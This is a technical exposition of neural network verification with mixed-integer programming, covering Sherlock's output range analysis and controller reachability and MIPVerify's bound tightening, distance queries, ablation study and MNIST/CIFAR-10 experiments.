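The output rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2, rises to 2 at x = 3 and returns to 0 at x = 4. Suppose δ = 0.1 and the search starts at x = 0.4, where the output is 0.4. Only the first neuron is active from there up to x = 1, so the linear program moves the search directly to x = 1. The output there is 1 and falls on both sides, so the local search stops. Gurobi then searches for an output of at least 1.1 and might return x = 2.6, where the output is 1.2. The same neurons stay active between x = 2 and x = 3, and the next local search ends at x = 3 with an output of 2. Gurobi proves that no input reaches 2.1, and Sherlock returns u = 2.1, exactly δ above the true maximum.

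### Why the loop ends and the bound holds

Let u* be the true maximum and u0 the output at the random starting point. A climb never lowers the output, and each point Gurobi returns raises it by at least δ, so Gurobi can return at most (u* − u0)/δ points. Dutta and colleagues give this ratio, rounded up, as the limit on the number of rounds, but if the ratio is a whole number, the last, unsuccessful call to Gurobi may add one more round. In the example the limit is 16, and the search took two rounds.

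When the loop ends, u satisfies both conditions, u* ≤ u and u ≤ u* + δ. The first holds because Gurobi has proved that no input in P reaches u. The second holds because û is the output at an actual input, so û ≤ u*, and u = û + δ.

The proof hardly depends on the local search. A search that only returned its starting point would still lead to a correct bound, but after more rounds. But the proof does depend on Gurobi's last answer, so the bound can be wrong if M is too small or if the solver wrongly reports that no solution exists.

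The limit on rounds also doesn't limit the running time, since each call to Gurobi is an NP-hard problem and the last one always requires a complete proof. Sherlock usually needs few rounds. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that first described Sherlock, used a δ of 0.001 and reported averages between 2 and 24 rounds for different families of random networks, with a maximum of 407 for any single network.

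### When the climb saves work

Dutta and colleagues compare the cost of the combined method with that of giving Gurobi the whole maximization at once. Let N₁ be the number of search nodes in the single large run, N₂ the total number of nodes in all of Sherlock's calls to Gurobi, and K the number of climbs. If solving the linear program at a node takes time t on average and a climb takes time s, the combination is faster when

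N₁·t > N₂·t + K·s.

Gradient search can find a very good solution early with little computation, and the solver can discard more nodes by using that solution as its incumbent.

A good solution does not tighten the relaxation, however. If the relaxed maximum at a node is well above u*, the solver has to split that node even if it already has the best input. Loose big-M constants create many such nodes, and Sherlock uses a single loose M derived from interval arithmetic. A new solution can also change the solver's later decisions, such as which variable to branch on, possibly for the worse. Dutta and colleagues cite these decisions as their reason for comparing the two methods by experiment rather than by analysis. Finally, the climbs take time, and on an easy problem they may take more than they save.

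### The 2017 preprint: random and trained networks

In the preprint, Dutta and colleagues first tried Sherlock on random networks. They generated 100 networks of each kind, with every input between −1 and 1, and varied the share of non-zero weights, which were random numbers between −1 and 1. The time limit was 20 minutes per network. For comparison they ran Reluplex, which checks a given bound but doesn't compute one. They therefore called it repeatedly on smaller and smaller intervals until they had located the output range to within 0.01.

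| Inputs | Hidden layers | Non-zero weights | Solved by Sherlock | Solved by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 50% | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 8 of 10 | 20% | 100 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 of 10 | 50% | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 of 10 | 95% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 91 | 7 |
| 10 | 5 of 50 | 5% | 99 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 of 50 | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 of 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Among networks with five layers of 50 neurons, Sherlock solved 99 when 5% of the weights were non-zero, 8 at 20%, and none at 50%. The comparison with Reluplex is less one-sided than the totals suggest, because many of Reluplex's failures were internal errors rather than timeouts, and the 12 networks it solved in the third row of the table included 8 on which Sherlock had failed.

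Sherlock solved trained networks more easily than random ones. Dutta and colleagues trained six networks to imitate known functions of two variables. Sherlock took 1.9 seconds on the smallest, with 100 neurons in one hidden layer, and just under 10 minutes on the largest, with six layers of 250. The largest has six times as many neurons as the random networks that Sherlock could never solve. But it has only two inputs, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference is due to training. Reluplex found the output range for two of the six networks within an hour.

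*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) compares a rival method with Sherlock using these six running times. The method bounds the output without a MILP solver, by using a limit on how fast the output can change with the input (a Lipschitz constant). The paper reports 0.4 to 15.1 seconds on six networks of the same kind and an average speed-up of 36 times over Sherlock. The comparison is weak because the paper copies Sherlock's times from the preprint but trains its own networks and uses inputs from 0 to 10 instead of −1 to 1. It also says Sherlock ran on a 23-core workstation, whereas the preprint names a three-core laptop for these runs. The rival method estimates the Lipschitz constant from the slopes between points it has already evaluated, so a steeper stretch between those points could make its bounds wrong.

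The preprint also includes a controller with three inputs and two hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons. Dutta and colleagues found that the controller's command lies between −2.69 and 3.00 for all states with coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5. An engineer could compare these limits with what the machine's motor can deliver.

### Ten separate ranges for one MNIST image

The largest input in the preprint is an MNIST image. The network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, and ten outputs, one score per digit. Dutta and colleagues chose one image that the network classifies as a 5 and allowed changes to a 5-by-10-pixel block in the top left corner. Sherlock then computed the range of each score.

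| Digit | Range of its score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9.62 to 13.4 |
| 3 | 3.365 to 5.71 |
| 9 | 3.39 to 5.3 |
| 8 | 2.31 to 3.5 |
| 6 | 1.24 to 2.25 |
| 0 | 0 to 0.763 |
| 7 | 0.016 to 0.592 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0 |

The score for 5 never falls below 9.62 and no other score rises above 5.71, so no permitted change to the block can alter the label. The proof covers only one image and 50 of its 784 pixels, in a corner that is blank in most MNIST images. The preprint does not give the solving time or how much each pixel could change, so the result provides little evidence about robustness at a perturbation radius ε, where every pixel may change at once.

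The gradient search also works as an attack without Gurobi. Dutta and colleagues used it to change selected pixels in images so that the network classified a 0 as an 8 and a 1 as a 2.

A digit is an impossible label if the ten ranges leave no room for its score to be the highest, as in the example of the 5. The preprint wrongly claims the converse as well, that a digit is a possible label whenever the ranges do leave room. Such a label may still be impossible, because the highest score of one digit and the lowest score of another may belong to different images.

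Separate output ranges prove robustness if they do not overlap, but a robust network can have overlapping ranges. In the two-input network from the first section, the hidden outputs r1 and r2 range from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 1, and r2 never exceeds r1. If r1 and r2 were the scores of two labels, the second label could never beat the first, but the ranges alone would still allow it to win with r1 = 0 and r2 = 1.

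The remedy is to bound the difference between two scores, as in the robustness queries of the first section. One can add this difference to the network as another output, and Sherlock then needs nine minimizations for ten digits. In *Sherlock*, a later overview of the tool, Dutta, Kushner and colleagues recommend rewriting the network in this way for verification questions in general, so that the property becomes an output range.

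### Sixteen networks against plain Gurobi

The preprint compared Sherlock only with Reluplex, so it didn't show whether the gradient searches helped. In the 2018 conference paper, Dutta and colleagues also ran Gurobi alone on the same encoding, using 16 networks with 100 to 6,845 neurons. Five of the networks imitate functions of two variables, and the other eleven come from control problems and have three or four inputs. The paper raised the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.05.

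The table gives the results for eleven of the networks, with the number of search nodes in brackets for the runs on one core. All times are CPU time summed over all cores, so a run listed as 4 hours 10 minutes on 23 cores could finish in about 11 minutes if every core were busy throughout.

| Neurons | Sherlock, 1 core | Plain Gurobi, 1 core | Sherlock, 23 cores | Plain Gurobi, 23 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
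| 100 | 0.4 s (44) | 0.3 s (25) | 1 s | 2.3 s |
| 500 | 2 s (138) | 2.9 s (257) | 7.8 s | 12.6 s |
| 762 | 37.8 s (685) | 56.4 s (2,200) | 3 min 47 s | 4 min 41 s |
| 778 | 12.5 s (12) | 4.3 s (73) | 18.3 s | 1 min 11 s |
| 1,000 | 1 min 20 s (4,800) | 35.6 s (5,300) | 3 min 52 s | 3 min 52 s |
| 1,527 | 56.4 s (483) | 2 min 11 s (560) | 5 min 44 s | 55 min |
| 2,292 | 8 min 11 s (2,300) | 1 h 1 min (16,000) | 24 min | 3 h 46 min |
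| 2,340 | 17 min 12 s (24,000) | 18 min 58 s (19,000) | 50 min | 1 h 26 min |
| 3,057 | 1 h 7 min (15,000) | 15 h 1 min (150,000) | 4 h 10 min | 61 h 8 min |
| 3,822 | 5 h 57 min (30,000) | timeout | 72 h 39 min | 111 h 35 min |
| 6,845 | 3 min 27 s (1) | timeout | 2 min 51 s | timeout |

On one core, Sherlock was faster than plain Gurobi on the six largest networks, all with more than 1,000 neurons. Gurobi was faster on eight of the ten smaller networks, but by at most about 45 seconds. The exceptions are the networks listed in the table with 500 and 762 neurons.

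Several rows illustrate both sides of the inequality. On the network with 3,057 neurons, the climbs cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the time by a factor of 13. On the one with 778 neurons, Sherlock explored 12 nodes instead of 73 but took three times as long, presumably because of the climbs. With 2,340 neurons, it explored more nodes than plain Gurobi but finished slightly earlier, so the average time per node must have differed between the two runs, contrary to the inequality's assumption.

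On 23 cores, Sherlock used less CPU time on 14 of the 16 networks, tied on one, and used more on one small network. But it explored fewer nodes on only 7. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the parallel search, in which some threads may explore nodes that turn out to be unnecessary.

The largest network, with 6,845 neurons in 127 layers, was not the hardest. Sherlock finished it in a few minutes because its first gradient search happened to reach the maximum output, and the LP relaxation at the root then ruled out any output more than 0.05 higher. Plain Gurobi could solve a similar relaxation, so it probably lacked a good solution to compare with the bound, or it may have had to close the gap more tightly. The paper does not state whether plain Gurobi could also stop within 0.05 of the optimum. If it could not, part of Sherlock's advantage comes from having an easier task. The table also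 gives only one time per network, although Sherlock starts from a random point.

Reluplex had an easier task than either, since it only had to confirm the bound Sherlock had found. It finished on 6 of the 16 networks, taking between 9 seconds and 1 hour 35 minutes, and stopped with an internal error on the other 10.

One way to handle larger networks is to shrink them before calling the solver. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, replace the network with one that has fewer neurons and interval weights, chosen so that its outputs include all those of the original. They then solve a MILP for the smaller network. The resulting range contains the true one but may be wider, and a more precise range takes longer to compute.

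### Controllers and the machines they steer

Like NSVerify, Sherlock can also analyse the feedback loop between a controller and its machine over several time steps, provided that a second ReLU network approximates the machine (the "plant", in control engineering). Chaining copies of the two networks, one pair per step, gives a single feed-forward ReLU network, and Sherlock can bound the state after the last step. For both tools, the proof applies to the approximation rather than to the real machine.

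Dutta and colleagues applied this method to a system with three state variables. The plant network had 300 hidden neurons and the controller had five hidden layers. Starting from a box of states with sides of 0.05, they computed boxes that contain all the states reachable at later steps. They stopped when a box lay entirely inside the target, the region within 0.05 of the origin in each coordinate. This proves that the controller steers the plant network to the target from every state in the starting box.

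Boxes can fit the true set of states poorly. *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, by Dutta, Jha and colleagues, therefore also bounds other linear expressions in the state variables, such as the sum of two coordinates. Each expression requires one minimization and one maximization, and the resulting bounds together define a polyhedron that contains the reachable states. The polyhedron from one step is the input set for the next.

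The paper states that after i steps, with a tolerance of ε per query, every bound is at most iε beyond the best possible one. Here ε is the δ of the range query, not a perturbation radius. The claim cannot be true in general, because if one step of the system multiplies differences by ten, an excess of ε after the first step grows to 10ε in the second, which also adds its own ε. The polyhedron may also contain states that the system cannot reach, and the next step has to start from these too. The bounds remain safe, but they can be looser than the best possible ones by much more than iε.

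Unrolling several steps into one network avoids the intermediate polyhedra but makes the program larger. Dutta and colleagues tried this on seven control problems with two to four state variables. Proving that all trajectories reach a target region took 7.5 seconds for the easiest problem, one step at a time, and 63 minutes for the hardest, five steps at a time. For the hardest problem, they also proved that the target region is stable by unrolling 16 steps, which took 112 minutes.

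### Replacing the plant network with differential equations

Engineers often have differential equations for the plant, so a proof about an imitation of it is unsatisfying. Flow* computes sets containing all solutions of such equations. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, found that the obvious way to combine Flow* with Sherlock worked on none of their benchmarks. Flow* computed the possible states up to the next command, Sherlock computed the range of commands for those states, and the two steps repeated.

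The controller gives each state one particular command, but the range doesn't show which command belongs to which state, so Flow* has to assume that every command in the range can occur in every state. This makes the next set of states too large, which in turn makes the next range of commands too wide, and the errors compound. On TORA, in which a rotating weight is meant to bring a cart on a spring to rest, the computed sets became useless after two commands.

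Their solution preserves how the command depends on the state. For the current set of states, they fit a polynomial p to sampled outputs of the controller F, then find an interval that contains F(x) − p(x) for every state x in the set. Because a MILP cannot contain a polynomial, they first replace p with a piecewise linear function and prove a bound on the error this introduces. Each piece takes one 0/1 variable in the encoding. Sherlock then uses gradient search and the MILP solver to bound the difference between the network and the piecewise linear function. Adding the two error bounds gives the interval. Flow* receives the polynomial plus this interval in place of the controller.

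For TORA, whose controller has 300 neurons, the fitted polynomial was almost linear and stayed within 0.018 of the controller's output on the initial set of states. Dutta and colleagues used it to follow the cart for all 20 commands in 37 seconds, starting from a larger set than in the failed attempt. Over ten benchmarks, the total time ranged from 6.5 seconds to 18 minutes. Sherlock's share ranged from less than 1% for a model of a car, where the differential equations took almost all the time, to 93% for a controller with 500 neurons. The method still has difficulty with large initial sets, on which no simple polynomial fits the network well, and with systems whose trajectories spread apart before they converge.

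*ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes, without ranking the tools, a friendly competition for neural network controllers in which Sherlock used this method. Sherlock produced proofs for four of the five problems, including TORA in 19 seconds and the car in about five and a half minutes. For an adaptive cruise control system, the proof covered only lead cars starting between positions 90 and 91, while the problem allowed 90 to 110. Covering the remaining range would have needed further runs. Sherlock had no result for the fifth problem, a cart with a pole, whose controller switches abruptly between two forces.

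Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2019) also use verification to guide training in *Demo Abstract*. When a proof fails, they use gradient search to look for a real trajectory that violates the specification, since the computed sets may include violations that cannot occur. If they find one, they add it to the training data and repeat training and verification until the proof succeeds or training fails to produce a suitable controller.

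The overview of the tool also describes a medical use. A network predicts the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes one hour ahead, from three hours of glucose and insulin readings. Dutta and colleagues used Sherlock's techniques to choose insulin doses that keep the prediction in the healthy range. The guarantee applies to the predicted glucose, so its value to the patient depends on the network's accuracy.

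## MIPVerify: computing bounds before solving

Before leaving the search to the solver, MIPVerify computes bounds for each neuron separately, using only the inputs that the query allows. These bounds provide tighter constants than Sherlock, which focuses on the search and gives Gurobi a single loose constant for the whole network. On the network in MIPVerify's main speed test, computing the bounds takes 98% of the time, and the solver then decides more than 95% of the test images without branching.

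MIPVerify is a Julia package that builds its mixed-integer programs with JuMP, a modelling library that can pass the same program to different solvers. Its documentation recommends Gurobi or the open-source solver HiGHS. The project began with *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng and Tedrake, 2017), which searched for the smallest change to an image that makes a network assign it a chosen wrong label, using MNIST networks with 60 and 72 hidden neurons. The later version (Tjeng et al., ICLR 2019) handles networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, mainly because it computes the bounds more efficiently.

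### The allowed images

The small convolutional network from the first section has 4,804 ReLUs. To check its robustness around an MNIST test image with a radius of ε = 0.1, MIPVerify creates one variable per pixel and gives it the range the query allows. A pixel of value 0.5 can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, but a background pixel of value 0 can only lie between 0 and 0.1, because pixel values can't be negative. Much of an MNIST image is background, so this halves the range of many pixels.

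Tjeng and colleagues call the resulting set the restricted input domain. The bounds hold only for this set, so the tool has to recompute them for each new image or value of ε.

The method works for any set that is a union of polytopes (shapes with flat faces), not only for a box. Tjeng and Tedrake used this to study blurred images. Each pixel of a blurred image is a weighted average of a 5-by-5 block of the original, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The solver chooses the 25 weights, and every pixel is a linear function of them. On the two small networks, some blur could make the network label an image as a given wrong digit in only 43% and 47% of cases. For a small share of the images, the solver proved that no blur of this kind changes the label.

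### Bounding a neuron in stages

MIPVerify goes through the network layer by layer. Consider a neuron with weights wⱼ and constant b, whose inputs from the previous layer lie between lⱼ and uⱼ. Interval arithmetic gives the upper bound on its pre-activation as

u = b + (sum of wⱼ·uⱼ over the positive weights) + (sum of wⱼ·lⱼ over the negative weights).

Swapping lⱼ and uⱼ gives the lower bound. In the first hidden layer, these bounds are exact for a box of images, because the pixels vary independently. Deeper neurons receive inputs that depend on the same pixels, and interval arithmetic ignores this dependence, so the bounds become looser.

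A linear program can take part of the dependence into account. It maximises or minimises the pre-activation subject to the constraints for all earlier layers, with the triangle relaxation in place of each unstable ReLU. This requires up to two linear programs per neuron, and many would be unnecessary. If interval arithmetic has already placed a pre-activation between 3 and 8, the neuron is stable and its encoding is y = x, which a narrower range would not change.

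The tool therefore starts with the cheap method and continues only while the sign is open. Tjeng and colleagues call this progressive bounds tightening:

1. Compute an upper bound by interval arithmetic. If it is at most 0, return, because the neuron always outputs 0.
2. Compute a lower bound by interval arithmetic. If it is at least 0, return, because the output always equals the pre-activation.
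3. Solve a linear program for the upper bound and keep the smaller of the two upper bounds. If it is at most 0, return.
4. Solve a linear program for the lower bound and keep the larger of the two lower bounds. If it is at least 0, return.
5. Give the neuron a 0/1 variable, with the best l and u found so far as its constants.

Computing the upper bound first within each stage also saves work, because a neuron that it shows to be always off does not need a lower bound. In the convolutional network at ε = 0.1, an average of 3,130 ReLUs per image are provably always off and 1,553 are provably always on. The solver needs a 0/1 variable only for the remaining 121, about 2.5% of the neurons.

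Extending the two-input example from the first section shows how the methods differ. Suppose o = r1 − r2 is the pre-activation of a ReLU in a second hidden layer instead of the network's output.

| Method | Bounds on o | Status of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 2 | unstable |
| Linear program | −2/3 to 2 | unstable |
| Exact | 0 to 2 | stable, always on |

The upper bound of 2 is exact from the start, since o reaches it at x1 = x2 = 1. The lower bound is harder, and its three values are those given in the first section.

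After step 4 the neuron therefore gets an unnecessary 0/1 variable, but the linear program has still improved the neuron's constants. At o = 0, where the true output is 0, the relaxation allows an output of up to 2/3 with the interval bounds, but only up to 1/2 with l = −2/3.

### A full integer program for one neuron

To find the exact bound, the tool must keep the 0/1 variables of the earlier layers while it minimises o. MIPVerify offers this as a third method. Fischetti and Jo did the same for every neuron, and Cheng and colleagues did it with only the two preceding layers. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of 0/1 variables in those layers, so the method becomes slow deep in a network. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023), a study of how much tightening is worthwhile, notes that computing the exact bound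 is itself NP-hard.

The solver does not have to finish, however. Cheng and colleagues wrote that such programs give correct bounds only if the solver reaches the optimum, but Tjeng and colleagues disagree. While minimising o, the solver keeps an incumbent, which is the best value found so far, and a proven lower bound. The lower bound can safely be used as l at any time, because the true minimum cannot be below it. The true minimum may be far below the incumbent, so using the incumbent as l could exclude real behaviour of the network.

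In the example, the solver might begin with the input x1 = x2 = 1 as its incumbent, where o = 2. The root relaxation gives a lower bound of −2/3. If time ran out then, l = −2/3 would be valid, but l = 2, the incumbent's value, would be badly wrong. If the solver next splits h2, both children have a minimum of 0, so the lower bound rises to 0 and the neuron is stable. If it splits h1 first and stops after three nodes, the lower bound is still −2/3, which is valid but no tighter than the linear program's.

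Fischetti and Jo had already used the safe number, which they describe as the solver's "optimistic estimate". The current tool limits each of these programs to 20 seconds by default, according to the *Single Image* page of MIPVerify's documentation. When the limit expires, the tool keeps the better of the solver's bound and the one from interval arithmetic, as MIPVerify's *Core Operations* explains. If the solver stops for some other reason, the tool issues a warning and uses the interval bound.

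Computing tighter bounds sometimes takes more time than it saves. A tutorial for MIPVerify takes the first MNIST test image, a 7, and a network with 60 hidden neurons, and searches for the closest image that the network labels 9. It repeats the search with each of the three methods for computing bounds.

| Method for the bounds | Total time (s) | Main search (s) | Search nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
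| Interval arithmetic | 52 | 52 | 3,276 |
| Linear programs | 44 | 43 | 2,020 |
| Integer programs | 360 | 59 | 2,616 |

With integer programs, the preparation took five minutes and the main search was slower than with either other method. Each method was run once, and small changes in the constants can make a solver branch differently, so the node counts partly reflect chance. All three runs allowed every pixel to take any value from 0 to 1, and in all three, each of the 60 neurons needed a 0/1 variable. Better methods could narrow the ranges but not remove any variables.

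MIPVerify now uses integer programs by default to compute bounds. In the experiments for the 2019 paper, Tjeng and colleagues computed them using only interval arithmetic and linear programs.

### Labels that can still win

MIPVerify also computes bounds for the last layer. If the highest score a label can reach is below the lowest score another label can reach, the first label can never be the prediction, so MIPVerify removes it from the query. Sherlock's ten ranges for the image of a 5 are enough to eliminate all nine other labels this way.

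The tool uses the same staged procedure to eliminate labels. It first bounds all the scores by interval arithmetic, then solves linear programs only for the labels that are still possible. On the convolutional network at ε = 0.1, it eliminates an average of 6.57 labels per image, which leaves two or three competing labels.

For these, the program needs the highest rival score. Write x₁, …, xₘ for the remaining scores, with bounds lᵢ and uᵢ, and y for their maximum. Each rival gets a 0/1 variable aᵢ that marks it as the winner:

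- y ≥ xᵢ for every i
- y ≤ xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)·(vᵢ − lᵢ) for every i, where vᵢ is the largest upper bound among the *other* rivals
- a₁ + … + aₘ = 1

The last condition selects exactly one rival as the winner. For that rival, the second condition becomes y ≤ xᵢ, which together with the first gives y = xᵢ. For any other rival, the second condition does not restrict y. Its right-hand side is xᵢ − lᵢ + vᵢ, which is at least vᵢ, and y cannot exceed vᵢ because a different rival has the highest score.

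Suppose three rivals have scores in the ranges 2 to 6, 1 to 5 and −1 to 1.5. The third can never beat the first, so the encoding omits it. The first then gets the constant 5 − 2 = 3 and the second gets 6 − 1 = 5. As with the ReLU, smaller constants give a tighter relaxation, and choosing vᵢ separately for each rival keeps them small. Tighter encodings exist. Anderson, Huchette, Ma and colleagues (2018) derived encodings of both the ReLU and the maximum that are strictly stronger than earlier ones, and they report substantially shorter solving times on image classifiers.

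Solving one program that covers all the target labels can be faster than solving a separate program for each. In the MIPVerify tutorial, finding the closest image classified as an 8 took 532 seconds, and finding the closest 9 took 45 seconds. A single search for the closest image with either label took 24 seconds. The closest 9 is less than half as far away as the closest 8, so the solver could presumably discard most of the search for an 8 once it had found a close enough 9. The gain might be smaller when the labels are equally far away, but the tutorial doesn't include a joint search of that kind.

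The final constraint compares y with the score of the correct label. Tjeng and colleagues require a counterexample to give another label a strictly higher score, but mixed-integer programs cannot contain strict inequalities. MIPVerify accepts a tie by default, as its documentation warns, but users can set a positive margin to require a strictly higher score. Under the default setting, a proof therefore rules out ties as well, and a counterexample may be only a tie.

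### Is there a counterexample, and how close is the nearest?

Once the constraints are complete, MIPVerify can run two kinds of query. The feasibility query is the robustness query from the first section, and the solver can stop at the first counterexample it finds. The minimum-distortion query finds the smallest change to the input that produces a wrong label. Its result also answers the feasibility query at every radius, but the solver must prove that no closer counterexample exists.

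The distance to be minimised enters through a few extra variables and constraints. Let x be the original image and x′ the changed one.

- **l∞**, the largest change to any pixel, needs one new variable e, with e ≥ x′ⱼ − xⱼ and e ≥ xⱼ − x′ⱼ for every pixel j. The solver minimises e.
- **l1**, the sum of the absolute changes, needs one such variable dⱼ per pixel. The solver minimises their sum.
- **l2**, the ordinary straight-line distance, needs no new variables. The solver minimises the sum of the squares (x′ⱼ − xⱼ)², so it must be able to handle a quadratic objective.

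The inequalities only force e and dⱼ to be at least as large as the changes they measure. Minimisation then lowers them until they equal those changes. A feasibility query with the l∞ distance doesn't need these variables or inequalities, since the limit ε is already part of each pixel's range.

In the tutorial, the smallest l∞ distance at which the 7 becomes a 9 is 0.046, and no other wrong label is closer. The search took about 43 seconds. The smallest l1 distance is 4.64, which took 56 seconds to find, and the smallest l2 distance is 0.705, which took 815 seconds. The l∞ solution typically changes large patches of the image by a small amount, because l∞ distance depends only on the largest change to any pixel.

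The solver can spend much of such a search proving that no closer counterexample exists. In the tutorial's run with interval bounds, it found the best image after 38 seconds, but had proved only that no counterexample was closer than 0.033. It needed another 14 seconds to close the gap between that bound and the image's distance. Tjeng and Tedrake saw a much larger difference when they minimised the l1 distance for ten images and each image's nine wrong labels. On the network with 72 hidden neurons, the slowest search took more than 30,000 seconds, but in each of the ten slowest searches, the solver had found an image within 10% of the smallest possible distance after 300 seconds.

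A minimum-distortion query has another disadvantage. There is no ε at the start, so the bounds on the neurons must hold for every valid image unless the user guesses a limit. The tutorial tries several, always for the label 9 and with bounds from linear programs:

| Limit on the change of each pixel | Result | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| none | closest image at 0.046 | 41–47 |
| 0.05 | closest image at 0.046 | 14 |
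| 0.03 | no such image exists | 0.6 |

A good guess cuts the time to about a third. A guess that is too low wastes little time here and still yields a proof, so a user can start with a small radius and increase it. The tutorial also uses the unrestricted search to look for a proof, with Gurobi set to stop as soon as its lower bound exceeds 0.02. That took 30 seconds, while the restricted query took 0.6 seconds to prove the stronger statement for 0.03.

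### Removing one measure at a time

In an ablation study, Tjeng and colleagues removed the measures one at a time and repeated the test on the convolutional network at ε = 0.1 to see how much each contributed. In the table, "build" is the time for computing the bounds, and "solve" is the time for solving the main program.

| Version | Build (s) | Solve (s) | Total (s) | Mean nodes | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
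| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0 |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0 |
| Without the restricted domain | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 650 | 0.47% |
| With symmetric constants | 4,465 | 133 | 4,598 | 1,279 | 3% |

With the full method, the solver needed an average of 1.91 nodes per image, but at most one for 99% of the images and 1,387 for the hardest. Running the method on all 10,000 test images took about ten hours on eight processors.

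In the second row, the tool uses linear programs for every neuron without trying interval arithmetic first. This doubles the build time. The mean number of nodes stays the same because progressive tightening skips only linear programs whose results would not change the encoding.

Removing the restricted domain shortens the build time but lengthens the solve time. The tool computes bounds that hold for all valid images and adds the limit of 0.1 per pixel only afterwards, so it can reuse the bounds for every image. But the solver receives looser constants and more 0/1 variables, and the solve time rises from 0.08 to 56 seconds. The average build time excludes the 3,593 seconds that the tool needs to compute the bounds once. This computation would take most of the time for a single query, but over the whole test set it adds only about a third of a second per image.

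The last version uses the symmetric constants −M and M from the first section. They slow down the solver, but 97% of the extra time is spent earlier, in the build stage. The linear programs for deep neurons include the relaxations of all earlier neurons, so loose constants in one layer weaken the bounds in the next.

It is not clear how much of this increase comes from the asymmetry alone. If the tool also gives symmetric constants to stable neurons, more than 4,600 neurons in this network would lose their simple encoding and need 0/1 variables again. MIPVerify's public repository has separate branches for symmetric bounds and for symmetric bounds "when unstable", so the developers evidently distinguished the two cases. Another branch keeps labels that cannot win, but the published table has no row for it, so the contribution of label elimination is unknown.

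### The claim to be faster than earlier MILP tools

From these results, Tjeng and colleagues conclude that MIPVerify should be several orders of magnitude faster than the tools of Lomuscio and Maganti, Cheng and colleagues, and Dutta and colleagues, which use symmetric constants. They expect it to be at least ten times as fast as the method of Fischetti and Jo, which has separate constants but does not restrict the domain. They ran none of these four tools because, they say, none had publicly available code.

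This seems to be wrong for Sherlock. The 2017 preprint by Dutta and colleagues cites no repository for the tool, but the conference version, which Tjeng and colleagues cite, does. That version appeared in April 2018, about a year before the ICLR conference, so a direct comparison may have been possible, at least for queries rewritten as the range of a difference between two scores.

The ablations are an uncertain substitute because almost all of the 4,598 seconds in the last row goes into linear programs that the earlier tools never solve. Lomuscio and Maganti choose a large M, and the other two groups rely mainly on quick estimates. The solving time of 133 seconds is a better guide to these tools. It is 38 times the full method's total, while the 4,598 seconds is 1,300 times that total.

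The real difference could be larger than 38. The earlier tools would start from looser constants than the ablated version, which had tightened its bounds with linear programs before making them symmetric. They also lack the other two measures, whereas each row of the table removes only one. The average also understates the solving time, because the 3% of images that timed out are counted as 1,200 seconds each. On the other hand, Cheng and colleagues already drop the 0/1 variables of stable neurons, which the ablated version may not do. "Several orders of magnitude" is therefore plausible for the simplest encodings but remains a guess.

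The table's result for MIPVerify without the restricted domain is a closer basis for estimating the speed of Fischetti and Jo's method, since both reuse the same bounds for every image. This version takes 16 times as long as MIPVerify with the restricted domain. Fischetti and Jo's integer programs can give tighter bounds than linear programs, but they had tested them only on networks with fewer than 200 hidden neurons. On a network with 4,804, many of these programs would probably reach their time limits.

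All these ratios come from a single network, which its designers trained so that a linear relaxation could prove its robustness. Restricting the domain makes nearly all of its neurons stable. In a network not trained this way, more neurons would probably stay unstable even in a small box, and the advantage could be smaller.

Tjeng and colleagues could compare MIPVerify's actual running times with those of Reluplex. MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times as fast on minimum-distortion queries with the l∞ distance for small MNIST networks. They took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, so differences between the machines may explain part of the gap, though hardly a factor of 100.

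## What MIPVerify decided on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In their main experiment, Tjeng and colleagues ran MIPVerify on eleven combinations of network and radius, nine with MNIST networks and two with CIFAR-10 networks, whereas the ablation study used one network at one radius. They ran each combination on all 10,000 test images and allowed up to 1,200 seconds of solving time per image. They obtained the exact adversarial error for five combinations. Of the 110,000 queries, 2,020 remained undecided, and 1,945 of those came from two networks.

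### Five architectures and three ways of training

Some of the networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights, called a filter, at many positions in the image. Each neuron still computes a weighted sum, so the encoding does not change. Tjeng and colleagues label the architectures as follows:

- **MLP_A** has one hidden layer of 500 neurons.
- **MLP_B** has two hidden layers of 200 neurons.
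- **CNN_A** is the small convolutional network from the ablation study. It has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and then a layer of 100 neurons. This makes 4,804 ReLUs on MNIST and 6,244 on the larger CIFAR-10 images.
- **CNN_B** has four convolutional layers and two layers of 512 neurons, with 48,064 ReLUs on MNIST.
- **RES** is a residual network with nine convolutional layers and 107,496 ReLUs on CIFAR-10. It has shortcut connections, which add the input of a block of layers to the block's output. This addition is linear, so it needs no 0/1 variables.

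Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are on the training images. All the networks in this experiment come from robust training, which tries to reduce the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause. Computing that highest loss exactly would take too long, so each training method estimates it.

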